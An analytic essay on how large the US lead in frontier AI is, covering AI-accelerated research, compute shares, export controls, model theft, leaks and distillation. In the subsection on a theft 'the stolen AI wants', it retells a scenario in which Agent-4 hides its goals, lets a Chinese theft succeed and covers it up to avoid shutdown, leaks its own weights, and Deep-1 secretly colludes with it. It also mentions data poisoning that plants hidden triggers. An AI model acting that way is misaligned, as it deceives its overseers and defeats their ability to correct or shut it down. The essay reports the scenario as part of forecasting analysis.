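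Treating the figure as a multiplier would be a mistake. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model, known as Spud, that its president described as the result of two years of research. Two years of ordinary human work arriving at once, followed by a few larger training runs, could produce the same bend in the curve without any help from AI. This explanation also fits the timing well.

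The perplexity measure also misses part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve and noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR note on why broader measures, including the Epoch index, show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning. The perplexity data are therefore weaker evidence of faster research than METR's work at Anthropic, despite the larger number.

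### How a speedup distorts the measured lead

A real doubling of speed would also distort the usual conversion of scores into months. Suppose a follower is seven months behind, or about 8 points on the Epoch index at 14 points a year, when the leader doubles its speed. Seven months later the gap would be 16 points, and dividing by the old rate of 14 points a year would give a lag of 14 months.

Seven months after the leader doubles its speed, the follower reaches the level the leader had when it sped up, so the lag is still seven months. If the follower then doubles its own speed, the lag will stay at seven months. If it can't, because the speedup depended on chips or know-how it doesn't have, the lag will grow by half a month every month. Scores from the first seven months look the same in both cases.

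METR investigated only Anthropic, so there is no comparable estimate of how much AI speeds up its rivals. OpenAI's tie with Anthropic on the Epoch index in November is some evidence that it hasn't been left behind. For the best Chinese companies, a large difference would show up mainly in 2027.

### Whether the loop keeps accelerating

A doubling is still far from a multiplier of 25. Reaching 25 requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, even without faster growth in computing power. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, studies whether that would happen. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he breaks this feedback loop into three links and revises his view of each.

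More capable models provide more research labor, and he now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to. The amount of labor at Anthropic seems to have grown quickly while scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress. The extra labor then has to produce more research, which the supply of chips for experiments could limit. His view of this link has changed only slightly. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that more labor barely helps but not against a milder view he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speedup at several times today's pace. Finally, more research has to produce more capable models, and he thinks that link is a little stronger than he had assumed.

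If a cap kept the multiplier from rising above five, a two-month lag could never become a gap of more than ten months of progress. Davidson also mentions that some algorithms may work only at larger scales of training, so researchers without more computing power couldn't find them, however many copies of an AI they had. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

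The AI Futures Project is more confident. Its current model forecasts when AI will take over coding and then simulates how automation changes the pace of research. For the coding forecast, the team's preferred method in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. This method assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so a speedup of 2 would become 3, then 5, then 9. The team had previously relied on the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete, but nobody knew what length would mean full automation.

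The METR result was unlikely under the model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of 1.7 or more by then at less than 4 percent. Among the simulated histories that match the new figure, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers is February 2027, six months earlier than in *AI 2027*. That median is later if the histories must also show a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

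Those histories are somewhat suspect because they come from the far end of a model's projections, and that model had just been wrong. The team's simpler extrapolations put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and all the authors expect it sometime in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

Lifland and colleagues also estimate that a speedup of 1.7 is five months ahead of the scenario. That is hard to reconcile with how the scenario splits progress between algorithms and computing power. If each provides half of normal progress, an overall speedup of 1.7 requires an algorithmic progress multiplier of 2.4, which OpenBrain has around the end of 2026. Diminishing returns may explain some of the difference. Lifland and colleagues compare today's pace with the historical one, while the scenario's multiplier compares the company's pace with what it could do at the same time without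 AI, which might be slower than in the past.

Forecasters who accept that AI research is speeding up still disagree about what comes next. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median, a lead of a few months would remain only that for many years. The leader's research multiplier has to average six for a two-month lag to contain one year of human-speed research, at least twice what Cotra infers for Anthropic.

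## How computing power sustains or erodes a lead

An automated researcher needs chips to run, test its ideas and train the next model. A rival that steals the leader's best AI and learns exactly how the leader built it will still fall behind if it has too few chips.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, estimates how a leading company divides its computing power. In 2024 it spends 40 percent on training runs, a third on serving customers and 4 percent on research experiments. By the end of 2027 experiments take 35 percent, while training falls to 20 percent and serving customers to 13 percent. Running the AI researchers takes only 6 percent, because running more of them would leave too few chips for their experiments. Dean calls this breakdown a best guess, and it assumes that AI takes over research as quickly as it does in the scenario.

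AI 2027 gives OpenBrain 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. American companies, including OpenBrain, have 70 percent in total, and China has 10 percent, down from 12 percent in mid-2026. DeepCent can use most of China's chips and has a stolen copy of Agent-2, but it still progresses at only about half OpenBrain's pace.

Cotra's simple model of research, in which labor and chips for experiments matter equally, shows how half the chips could mean half the pace:

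*pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labor × chips for experiments)*

If people do the research, a follower with as many good researchers as the leader but half as many chips works at √(1 × ½), or 71 percent, of the leader's pace. When AIs do the research, the amount of labor also depends on chips. The follower then has half the labor as well as half the experiments, so it works at √(½ × ½), or 50 percent, of the leader's pace. A shortage of chips therefore slows the follower more after automation, and hiring good people no longer makes up for it.

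A follower with equally good AI but 50 percent of the leader's computing power falls half a month further behind every month. DeepCent falls behind by only about a third of a month, which fits the supplement's figures better than the story's. In the supplement, Dean keeps China at about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power throughout and puts the leader at 16 to 18 percent around August, so China has roughly 70 percent as much as the leader.

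### Where the shares come from

Dean counts computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. He expects the world's total to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips get about 1.35 times better and manufacturers make about 1.65 times as many. Two steps limit production: making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and packaging, which joins this memory to the processor.

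Dean counts the chips that Chinese companies use, wherever the chips are. He estimates that the four biggest Chinese internet companies owned 9 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2024. He raises China's share to 14 percent by adding about half of the share owned by countries other than the United States and China, since much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably rent chips or smuggle them home. He expects China's share to slip only slightly by 2027, because he assumes that Washington enforces its export controls poorly and that China makes large numbers of its own chips. The bigger change in his forecast is that China devotes 90 percent of its computing power to developing advanced AI by the end of 2027, up from at most 40 percent in 2024.

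The leading company's share rises from 5 to 20 percent over the same three years. Dean reasons that a lead in AI compounds because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. But he calls this one of his more uncertain assumptions and says his "leading AI company" could stand for any of the top one to three. He uses OpenAI as the example, and Google, xAI and Anthropic each end up with more than half of OpenAI's share.

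| User | Dean's estimate, end of 2024 | Later estimate, end of 2025 | Dean's projection, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Google, AI development only | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Meta, AI development only | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| xAI | 2% | 4% | 12% |

### One dominant company?

The middle column comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Google DeepMind at 1.58 million. The percentages assume 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it isn't clear which company had more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives OpenAI a share of 10 to 15 percent, depending on how long buyers take to install their chips, and finds that the five companies together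 probably used less than half of the world's total.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, nearly three times what OpenAI used, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It rents much of this to cloud customers and uses some for products such as recommendation systems, so it could have overtaken OpenAI by reassigning chips it already owned. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, some from competitors. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. A company's share can therefore change quickly when an owner decides that renting out chips pays better than using them.

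Two companies appear to be pulling away from the rest in computing power in 2026. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*), Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI had started the year with 2 gigawatts of data center capacity and Anthropic with slightly less. He expected both to end it above 5. He estimated that the two were taking about 30 percent of the computing power added in 2026 and would take 40 to 50 percent in 2027. Their advantage is money. Patel said that a megawatt of AI capacity costs $10 million to $15 million and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one, so it can outbid almost anyone.

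Anthropic is also catching up with OpenAI in spending on computing. In both 2024 and 2025, its cloud bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion over the year.

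Dean's projection of how concentrated computing power will become looks reasonable, but *AI 2027* gives too large a share to one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power keeps growing a third faster than the world's, they will have 27 to 35 percent at the end of 2027, and Dean's figures for the two add up to 31. Each could then have roughly the share that OpenBrain has in the story. Neither would have much of an advantage over the other in chips, so any lead would have to come from better research.

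OpenBrain's secrecy may also be at odds with its growing share of computing power. Dean forecasts that the leading company's revenue will triple to $140 billion in 2027, although OpenBrain keeps its new models to itself until July. Dylan Patel warned that labs that hold back their best models earn less per megawatt as competitors catch up with the models they do sell, and then can't outbid others for chips. A real company would have to weigh the research advantage of keeping a model to itself against the chips it could buy with the revenue from selling it.

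### China's share

Dean's forecast of the world total has held up well so far. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million. (The total has been growing faster than he assumed for later years. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, against Dean's 2.25.)

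His figure for China looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Part of the difference is that Epoch leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably explains little of it. China would have needed about 1.4 million more H100-equivalents to reach 12 percent, and one estimate that Epoch cites for 2024 is a little over 100,000 smuggled chips. Epoch gives no figure for rented chips.

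Even so, the story's ratio of DeepCent's computing power to OpenBrain's may be about right. All the chips in China came to a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 60 percent of what OpenAI used. If Beijing had pooled them all, its project would have trailed OpenAI by about as much as DeepCent trails OpenBrain. But Beijing hadn't, and OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year. A forced merger of American companies could raise OpenBrain's share to 50 percent, which would leave DeepCent much further behind.

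### Whether China can build its way out

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he thinks China can outbuild the United States, because power and industrial capacity will limit the largest data centers. He expects a trillion-dollar computing cluster to need about 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States has, while American projects can wait years for permits.

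He also thought China's chips would be good enough. Its factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, the generation of Nvidia's older A100, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B delivered a half to a third as much computing power per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip. This gap has a limited effect on total costs because Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Manufacturing makes up less than 20 percent of a chip's price, and chips are at most 60 percent of the cost of a data center. Tripling the manufacturing cost would therefore make the whole data center at most 24 percent more expensive.

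By late 2026 the cost estimate looked about right, but China was making far fewer chips than Dean's argument requires. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that cost about $6.4 billion and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the $25,000 that Dean expected for chips made in 2025. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger's capacity at 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

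Huawei's main shortage is of memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them, but each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. Aschenbrenner noted that Huawei was still using Western memory, which was not under export controls at the time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Together, these ratios put Huawei's output of computing power at about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028.

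Anthropic cites a different analysis, in which Huawei makes 4 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The two analyses differ on whether Huawei is catching up, but on either estimate Huawei can't equip a project to match the American leaders before the end of the decade. Its main hope for better processors is stacking circuits, and the first Ascend chip made that way is due in 2030.

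China's cheap and plentiful electricity is less of an advantage when its chips need more power to do the same work. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while OpenAI's data centers averaged about 920 at the end of 2025. At those rates, China would need nearly twice the power for the same computing capacity. It may be able to supply that power, but building factories and power stations takes years, and the takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts nine months. The outcome of such a short race depends largely on the chips each side has at the start. Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger if the takeoff is slow or comes in the 2030s.

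### How the shares might look in 2031

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. Growth slows to 1.25-fold a year by the end, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States ends up with slightly less than 70 percent of the total, China with 15, Europe with 5, and the rest of the world with 11.

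China's projected 15 percent is a share of electrical power, up from about 11 percent now. Measured in H100-equivalents, China has only about 5 percent of the computing today. If its chips remain as inefficient relative to everyone else's, 15 percent of the power will give it less than 7 percent of the computing. The estimate also rests on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't independent support for that group's view of China.

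In the scenario's epilogue, Europe builds enough data centers to hold 15 percent of the world's computing power. Chip factories are already working near their limit, so the new data centers don't add to the world's total, and Europe gains about nine points of its share from the United States and one and a half from China. The larger share is meant to make foreign companies and governments more hesitant to cut Europe off from their AI, though it wouldn't necessarily produce a leading European project.

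### Export controls

Anthropic treats American policy as the main factor in China's share of computing power. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China and, with its allies, sales of the machines that make them. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the American lead is either 12 to 24 months or only a few months, depending largely on whether Washington closes the gaps in these rules.

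US export controls have several gaps. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the law covers chip sales, not remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to change that in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate hadn't passed it by May. China also still gets replacement parts and servicing for older chipmaking machines.

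The US government has also been loosening some of the rules. Exports of Nvidia's H20 had stopped after the government tightened controls, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power. But in April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so a sale of that size would quadruple what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. If the world total triples again in 2026, as it did in 2025, China would then have about 7 percent of it plus whatever Huawei adds, still well short of the 12 percent in *AI 2027*.

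Anthropic cites a study's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls. If the leader's computing power quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, it takes about 21 months to grow 11-fold. A follower with an eleventh as much would therefore be roughly 21 months behind if ability depended only on computing power, which is within Anthropic's range.

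The same method doesn't work for the present. The five largest American cloud companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, a ratio of about 13 to 1. By this reasoning China should already be almost two years behind, yet most measurements put it four to eight months behind. Anthropic attributes much of this difference of more than a year to smuggled and rented chips and to distillation, all of which Washington could restrict. If Chinese labs are instead catching up through published research and their own ideas, tighter controls will gain America much less than Anthropic hopes.

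### Do efficient algorithms make up for a shortage of chips?

Critics of export controls argue that a shortage forces Chinese researchers to find methods that need fewer chips. The small lag is some evidence for this. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes computing power, because researchers with more chips can run more experiments. A better algorithm also makes every chip more productive, so once the leader learns of it, the leader gains more from it than the follower.

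*AI 2027* accepts that a shortage of chips may once have encouraged efficiency, but considers the effect negligible when AIs do the research on both sides. The calculation of the follower's pace partly supports this view, since the side with more chips also has more AI researchers. The follower's AIs could still look specifically for methods that save chips, but the leader would have more AIs that could do the same.

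More efficient algorithms would still help a follower in one way, by reducing the number of chips it needs to run a very capable AI. In Dean's forecast, the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters (learned numbers) to 2 trillion during 2027, while improving from the level of a typical human researcher to vastly superhuman. By the end of the year, the leading company runs 600,000 copies on 6 percent of its chips. A rival with half as many chips could run 300,000 copies on the same share, if it had the model.

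## What theft, leaks and copying do to the gap

A follower with the chips to run the leader's AI may not need to develop it. It could steal the model weights, find out how the leader trained them, or distill the products the leader sells.

| Channel | What the follower gains | How fast the gain ages | What the follower still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A finished model that it can run and modify | From the day of the theft, as the leader improves its own copy | Chips, and the methods for building the next model |
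| Leaked secrets | Methods that make its chips more productive | As fast as the leader finds better methods, unless the leak continues | A trained model |
| Distillation | Training data written by a stronger model | The product may be months old when it goes on sale | Whatever the leader keeps in-house |

### A stolen model starts aging at once

Weights are the most valuable thing to steal. A thief who has them gets the model's abilities without the first-rate team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it, as Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained. (Helen Toner is a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.)

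But the leader still has the same model and keeps working on it. When the follower gets its copy running, it has the abilities that the leader had some time ago:

*lag once the stolen model is running = its age when stolen + time to put it to use*

Once a follower has a stolen model running well, its lag grows if it does research more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. Suppose a follower is six months behind, needs a month to get the stolen model running well, and then works at two-thirds of the leader's pace at that stage. Its lag then grows by a third of a month every month.

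| Time since the theft | Lag if the model was new | Lag if it was three months old | Lag without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | 6.3 months |
| 6 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 7.7 months | 10 months |

A year after stealing a new model, the follower is almost as far behind as it was before the theft. It would have been 10 months behind if it had stolen nothing, though, so the theft saves it more than five months. Stealing a model that is three months old saves less than half as much time.

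In *AI 2027*, China's leaders have to decide when to steal OpenBrain's model weights. In mid-2026 their hackers think they can do it, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. Stealing Agent-1 then would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50 percent. A later model would help more, but China might no longer be able to steal it. The leaders wait until February 2027 and take Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's research pace.

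*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain before the theft. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy is nearly new, but DeepCent needs about a month to get it running efficiently on its mix of chips. By the formula, DeepCent should be about one month behind in March.

The story gives no figure for March, but DeepCent is two months behind in August and, if OpenBrain keeps racing, three months behind in November. The lag would therefore grow by one month in the five months to August and by another in the next three. The story rounds to whole months, so the difference may mean little. But China also loses its last spy at OpenBrain in August, as Washington tightens its chip export rules, and both should make DeepCent fall behind faster.

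If DeepCent had still been six months behind in August, its AIs would have given it a progress multiplier of about 3.5 instead of 10, and the progress gap would have been about 60 months instead of 35. The theft also puts DeepCent ahead of OpenBrain's American rivals, judging by the AIs those rivals have released. Their new AIs in July only approach the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January.

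In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected a theft of this kind to have an even larger effect. He wrote that if China stole an AI that could automate AI research just before an intelligence explosion, any American lead would vanish. That is roughly true on the day of the theft, but whether the United States regains its lead depends on how fast China can work with the stolen AI. Aschenbrenner thought China might be able to build more data centers than the United States, whereas *AI 2027* gives DeepCent about half of OpenBrain's computing power, so OpenBrain starts to pull away again.

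### Secrets are easier to take but harder to use

Algorithmic secrets are much smaller than model weights. Toner notes that one may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often carry them in their heads when they change employers. Dean compares a leak of 1 kilobyte a month with a weights file of 2 terabytes. The file is 2 billion times the size of a month's leak, though Dean puts the difference at about a million times.

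RAND, a policy research organization, estimates that better algorithms have recently multiplied effective computing power by roughly three every year. A follower whose methods are a year out of date therefore needs three times as many chips to get the same result. Aschenbrenner used almost the same rate. His claim that stolen secrets would be as useful as a cluster at least 10 times bigger implies that China would otherwise be two years behind in algorithms.

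A month of secrets becomes more valuable as AI speeds up research. At the ordinary rate, a month of new methods makes chips about 10 percent more productive. By June 2027 in *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's research 10 times faster, so one month's discoveries would be as useful as having two and a half times as many chips if the same trend held. A month-old leak is also much further out of date by then, because OpenBrain has since done another 10 months of human-speed research.

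The follower still has to train a model with the methods it has learned. OpenBrain needs around three weeks and much of its computing power to train Agent-4. With half as many chips, DeepCent would need about six weeks even if it had the complete recipe. In the story, Russia's spies routinely steal secrets from American AI companies, but Russia has no large AI project that could use them.

A spy who stays in place helps a rival more than a single leak does, because the spy can keep passing on the leader's latest research. Dean assumes that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its secrets in 2024, rising to 2,000 in 2026. He puts the share working for China at half a percent in 2024, roughly the proportion of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project, and at 1 percent, or about 20 people, in 2026.

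AI then takes over most of the research, and OpenBrain cuts the number of people with access to 200. One spy remains among them until August 2027. China learns from this spy the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, which it can't steal.

Aschenbrenner was more hopeful that companies could protect their secrets if they tried. He thought only dozens of people at a lab need to know how a particular breakthrough works. Trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He conceded that strict security might slow a lab's research by 10 percent, but argued that keeping 90 percent of its progress is better than having all of it stolen.

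That is a good argument for the country as a whole, but an individual lab might lose its place to a domestic rival with looser security. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this and thought labs would need to tighten security together. A 10 percent slowdown sets a lab back a little over a month per year, which is more than OpenBrain's lead in the scenario with close rivals.

### Why China steals only one model

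Dean's forecast uses RAND's five security levels, each of which describes the strongest attacker a company can hold off. For weights, Dean requires a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt to steal them within two months.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | When OpenBrain's weights have this protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Before the story begins |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Through 2025 |
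| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | 2026 |
| 4 | States, in a standard operation | Up to $10 million | Spring 2027, after the theft |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion | Around the end of 2027 |

OpenBrain's secrets are less secure. Dean doubts that American companies could protect them even against crime syndicates in 2026, and he doesn't expect level 5 until 2028.

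Critics of the scenario find it odd that a state capable of stealing Agent-2 doesn't also steal Agent-3 and Agent-4. The team agrees that another theft is very plausible and says the choice was a toss-up. It settled on one theft mainly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make the next one much harder and slower. The team also thought that a project only two or three months behind would gain too little from a second theft.

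The first reason is the stronger one. In the story, a similar theft would take more than three months by May. If China started stealing the May version of Agent-3 that month, it would finish in August or later. By August, DeepCent has already reached OpenBrain's June level, so the stolen model would be no use.

The second reason understates the gain because it uses calendar months. In February 2027, DeepCent's six-month lag equals about 15 months of research at human speed. By September, its lag is down to two months but equals 59 months of human-speed research. Stealing a fresh copy of Agent-4 would therefore close a gap about four times as large as the one in February, so China would have a strong reason to try again if it could do so quickly.

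It is uncertain whether China could steal later models. American intelligence agencies in the story are confident that they would notice preparations for a larger operation, so OpenBrain's defense depends partly on their warning. Dean expects the best models to shrink during 2027, which would make them quicker to steal. One person who commented on the scenario before its release later guessed that China would have stolen at least the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights.

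Dean thinks OpenBrain could go from level 3 to level 5 in about 12 months with top-priority government help, which may also be optimistic. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a co-leader of a roughly 40-person industry task force said the task force's goal was to give American labs the option of level 5 within three years, ideally sooner. Unlike the task force, OpenBrain has superhuman AI to help with the work, but if it still took three years, the takeoff would be over before it finished.

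Most of the security professionals Dean polled anonymously expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030. Aschenbrenner cited a security expert who thought China could probably take the weights of an advanced AI even if a company did everything it could on its own to protect them. If theft is that easy, *AI 2027* overstates the lead OpenBrain can keep.

### A theft that the stolen AI wants

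In the AI Futures Project scenario of close rivals, China steals twice. It takes Agent-2 in early 2027, when DeepCent is more than six months behind, and DeepCent turns the model into its own AI, Deep-1.

The second theft is different because OpenBrain's AI helps. Agent-4 has goals of its own and expects OpenBrain to shut it down if the company discovers them. It also does much of OpenBrain's security work. It decides that DeepCent could give it computing power and perhaps an ally, so in early October it lets a Chinese attempt succeed and covers up the evidence. OpenBrain doesn't know about the theft and has no reason to tighten its defenses, so the main reason for having only one theft in *AI 2027* doesn't apply.

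OpenBrain finished Agent-4 in September, so the stolen model is about a month old at most. By the formula, stealing it could bring DeepCent nearly level with OpenBrain but not ahead. DeepCent gets ahead because the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down in late October, after tests suggest that it is working against its makers. DeepCent stops running its copies too, but by then Deep-1 has learned enough from Agent-4 to be nearly as capable. In early November, the United States is behind for the first time.

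China leads for about a month. OpenBrain is narrowly ahead again in early December, after the government has pooled most of the company's computing power with a competitor's.

In November, Agent-4 also publishes its own weights online. More than a dozen countries start using it, including Russia, India and Brazil. This gives them one of the best AIs in the world, but the United States has far more computing power and will soon pull ahead. Agent-4 expects to lose its advantage if it waits.

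A real government would have reasons to be wary of a stolen AI. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called China's incentives to steal American AI mixed. Research that Chinese officials have probably read shows that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. Lohn nevertheless thinks China is trying to acquire American expertise, hardware and models. In the scenario, DeepCent's managers have similar worries and warn Deep-1 to watch for American tricks, but Deep-1 secretly sides with Agent-4.

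### What thieves have taken so far

Nobody has publicly documented a theft like that of Agent-2. Toner listed three known cases in April 2026, and none involved the weights of a leading model.

- In 2023, someone obtained proprietary information about how OpenAI develops its AI.
- Linwei Ding took confidential files from Google in 2022 and 2023, many of them about its AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.
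- In April 2026, hackers took 4 terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

It is hard to say whether any of this shortened China's lag. Toner notes that chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Much of Mercor's data could help train an advanced model, but she doesn't say whether it reached a Chinese lab.

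In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He was thinking especially of breakthroughs in what would come after training on internet text, such as reinforcement learning. He also wrote that leaked secrets were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

China did get one of those breakthroughs, and sooner than he expected. In January 2025, seven months after the essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model competitive with OpenAI's o1, which had come out the month before. *AI 2027* puts the true gap at more than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for a long time.

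That doesn't show that anyone leaked it, since DeepSeek may have worked it out from public information. A commenter on *How did Leo do?*, a March 2026 check of the essay's forecasts, thought China had not used a state-sponsored cyberattack to steal weights or secrets, perhaps because distilling was cheaper. But successful spying leaves no public record, and two of Toner's three cases happened before the essay came out. Aschenbrenner was right that China would soon have the new methods, but there is no good public evidence that they leaked.

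Leopold Aschenbrenner expected models that anyone can download to fall far behind as leading labs stopped publishing their methods. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* calls this his clearest miss. That is evidence against his view that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, unless those secrets have been leaking all along.

### Distillation

A follower can distill a stronger model without breaking in anywhere, by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Google, for instance, distills its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

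OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in early 2026 that Chinese firms were distilling their models. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies said this broke their terms of service, which prohibit using a model's answers to build a competitor.

Toner stresses that distillation can't copy a whole model. It mostly provides training data, which lets the follower shorten or skip some stages of development. The follower still needs chips and a good training process of its own.

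Distillation also works only on models that the follower can use. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house during the first half of 2027. In July, four months after finishing Agent-3, it releases the less capable Agent-3-mini. DeepCent, two months behind, would learn little from it. In the scenario of close rivals, American companies release powerful agents in May and June because they need the revenue. A Chinese lab would have much more to distill there, although this plays no part in the story.

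Companies can also make distillation harder without withdrawing their products. According to Lohn, code that leaked from Anthropic in April 2026 included a routine for corrupting models trained to copy Claude. Toner warns that stricter checks would also flag some legitimate customers.

### How much does distillation explain?

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is not in itself illegal. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

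Distillation is common, but Toner objects to using it to build a commercial competitor. Academics also distill leading models, and most people in the field accept that.

Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three were anonymous, and each side had an interest in its answer.

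Toner's view is closer to that of the two people familiar with Chinese developers. She told the Senate in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese labs but is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they keep up. She thinks other causes, including Chinese researchers' own ideas, matter at least as much. She relied on public information, and the agencies may have learned more by September.

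Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in one ranking in July, and the timing supports her. If Moonshot used Opus 4.8 as a teacher, it had less than three months to collect the model's answers, train on them and overtake it. Moonshot could have spent longer distilling older Claude models, but it would then have needed another way to close the rest of the gap.

A better test would be to stop distillation and see whether the lag grows. The late-November estimate of a lag of up to nine months can't isolate the effect of distillation, because the crackdown on distillation coincided with export controls on chips.

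## How government intervention widens, narrows or moves the lead

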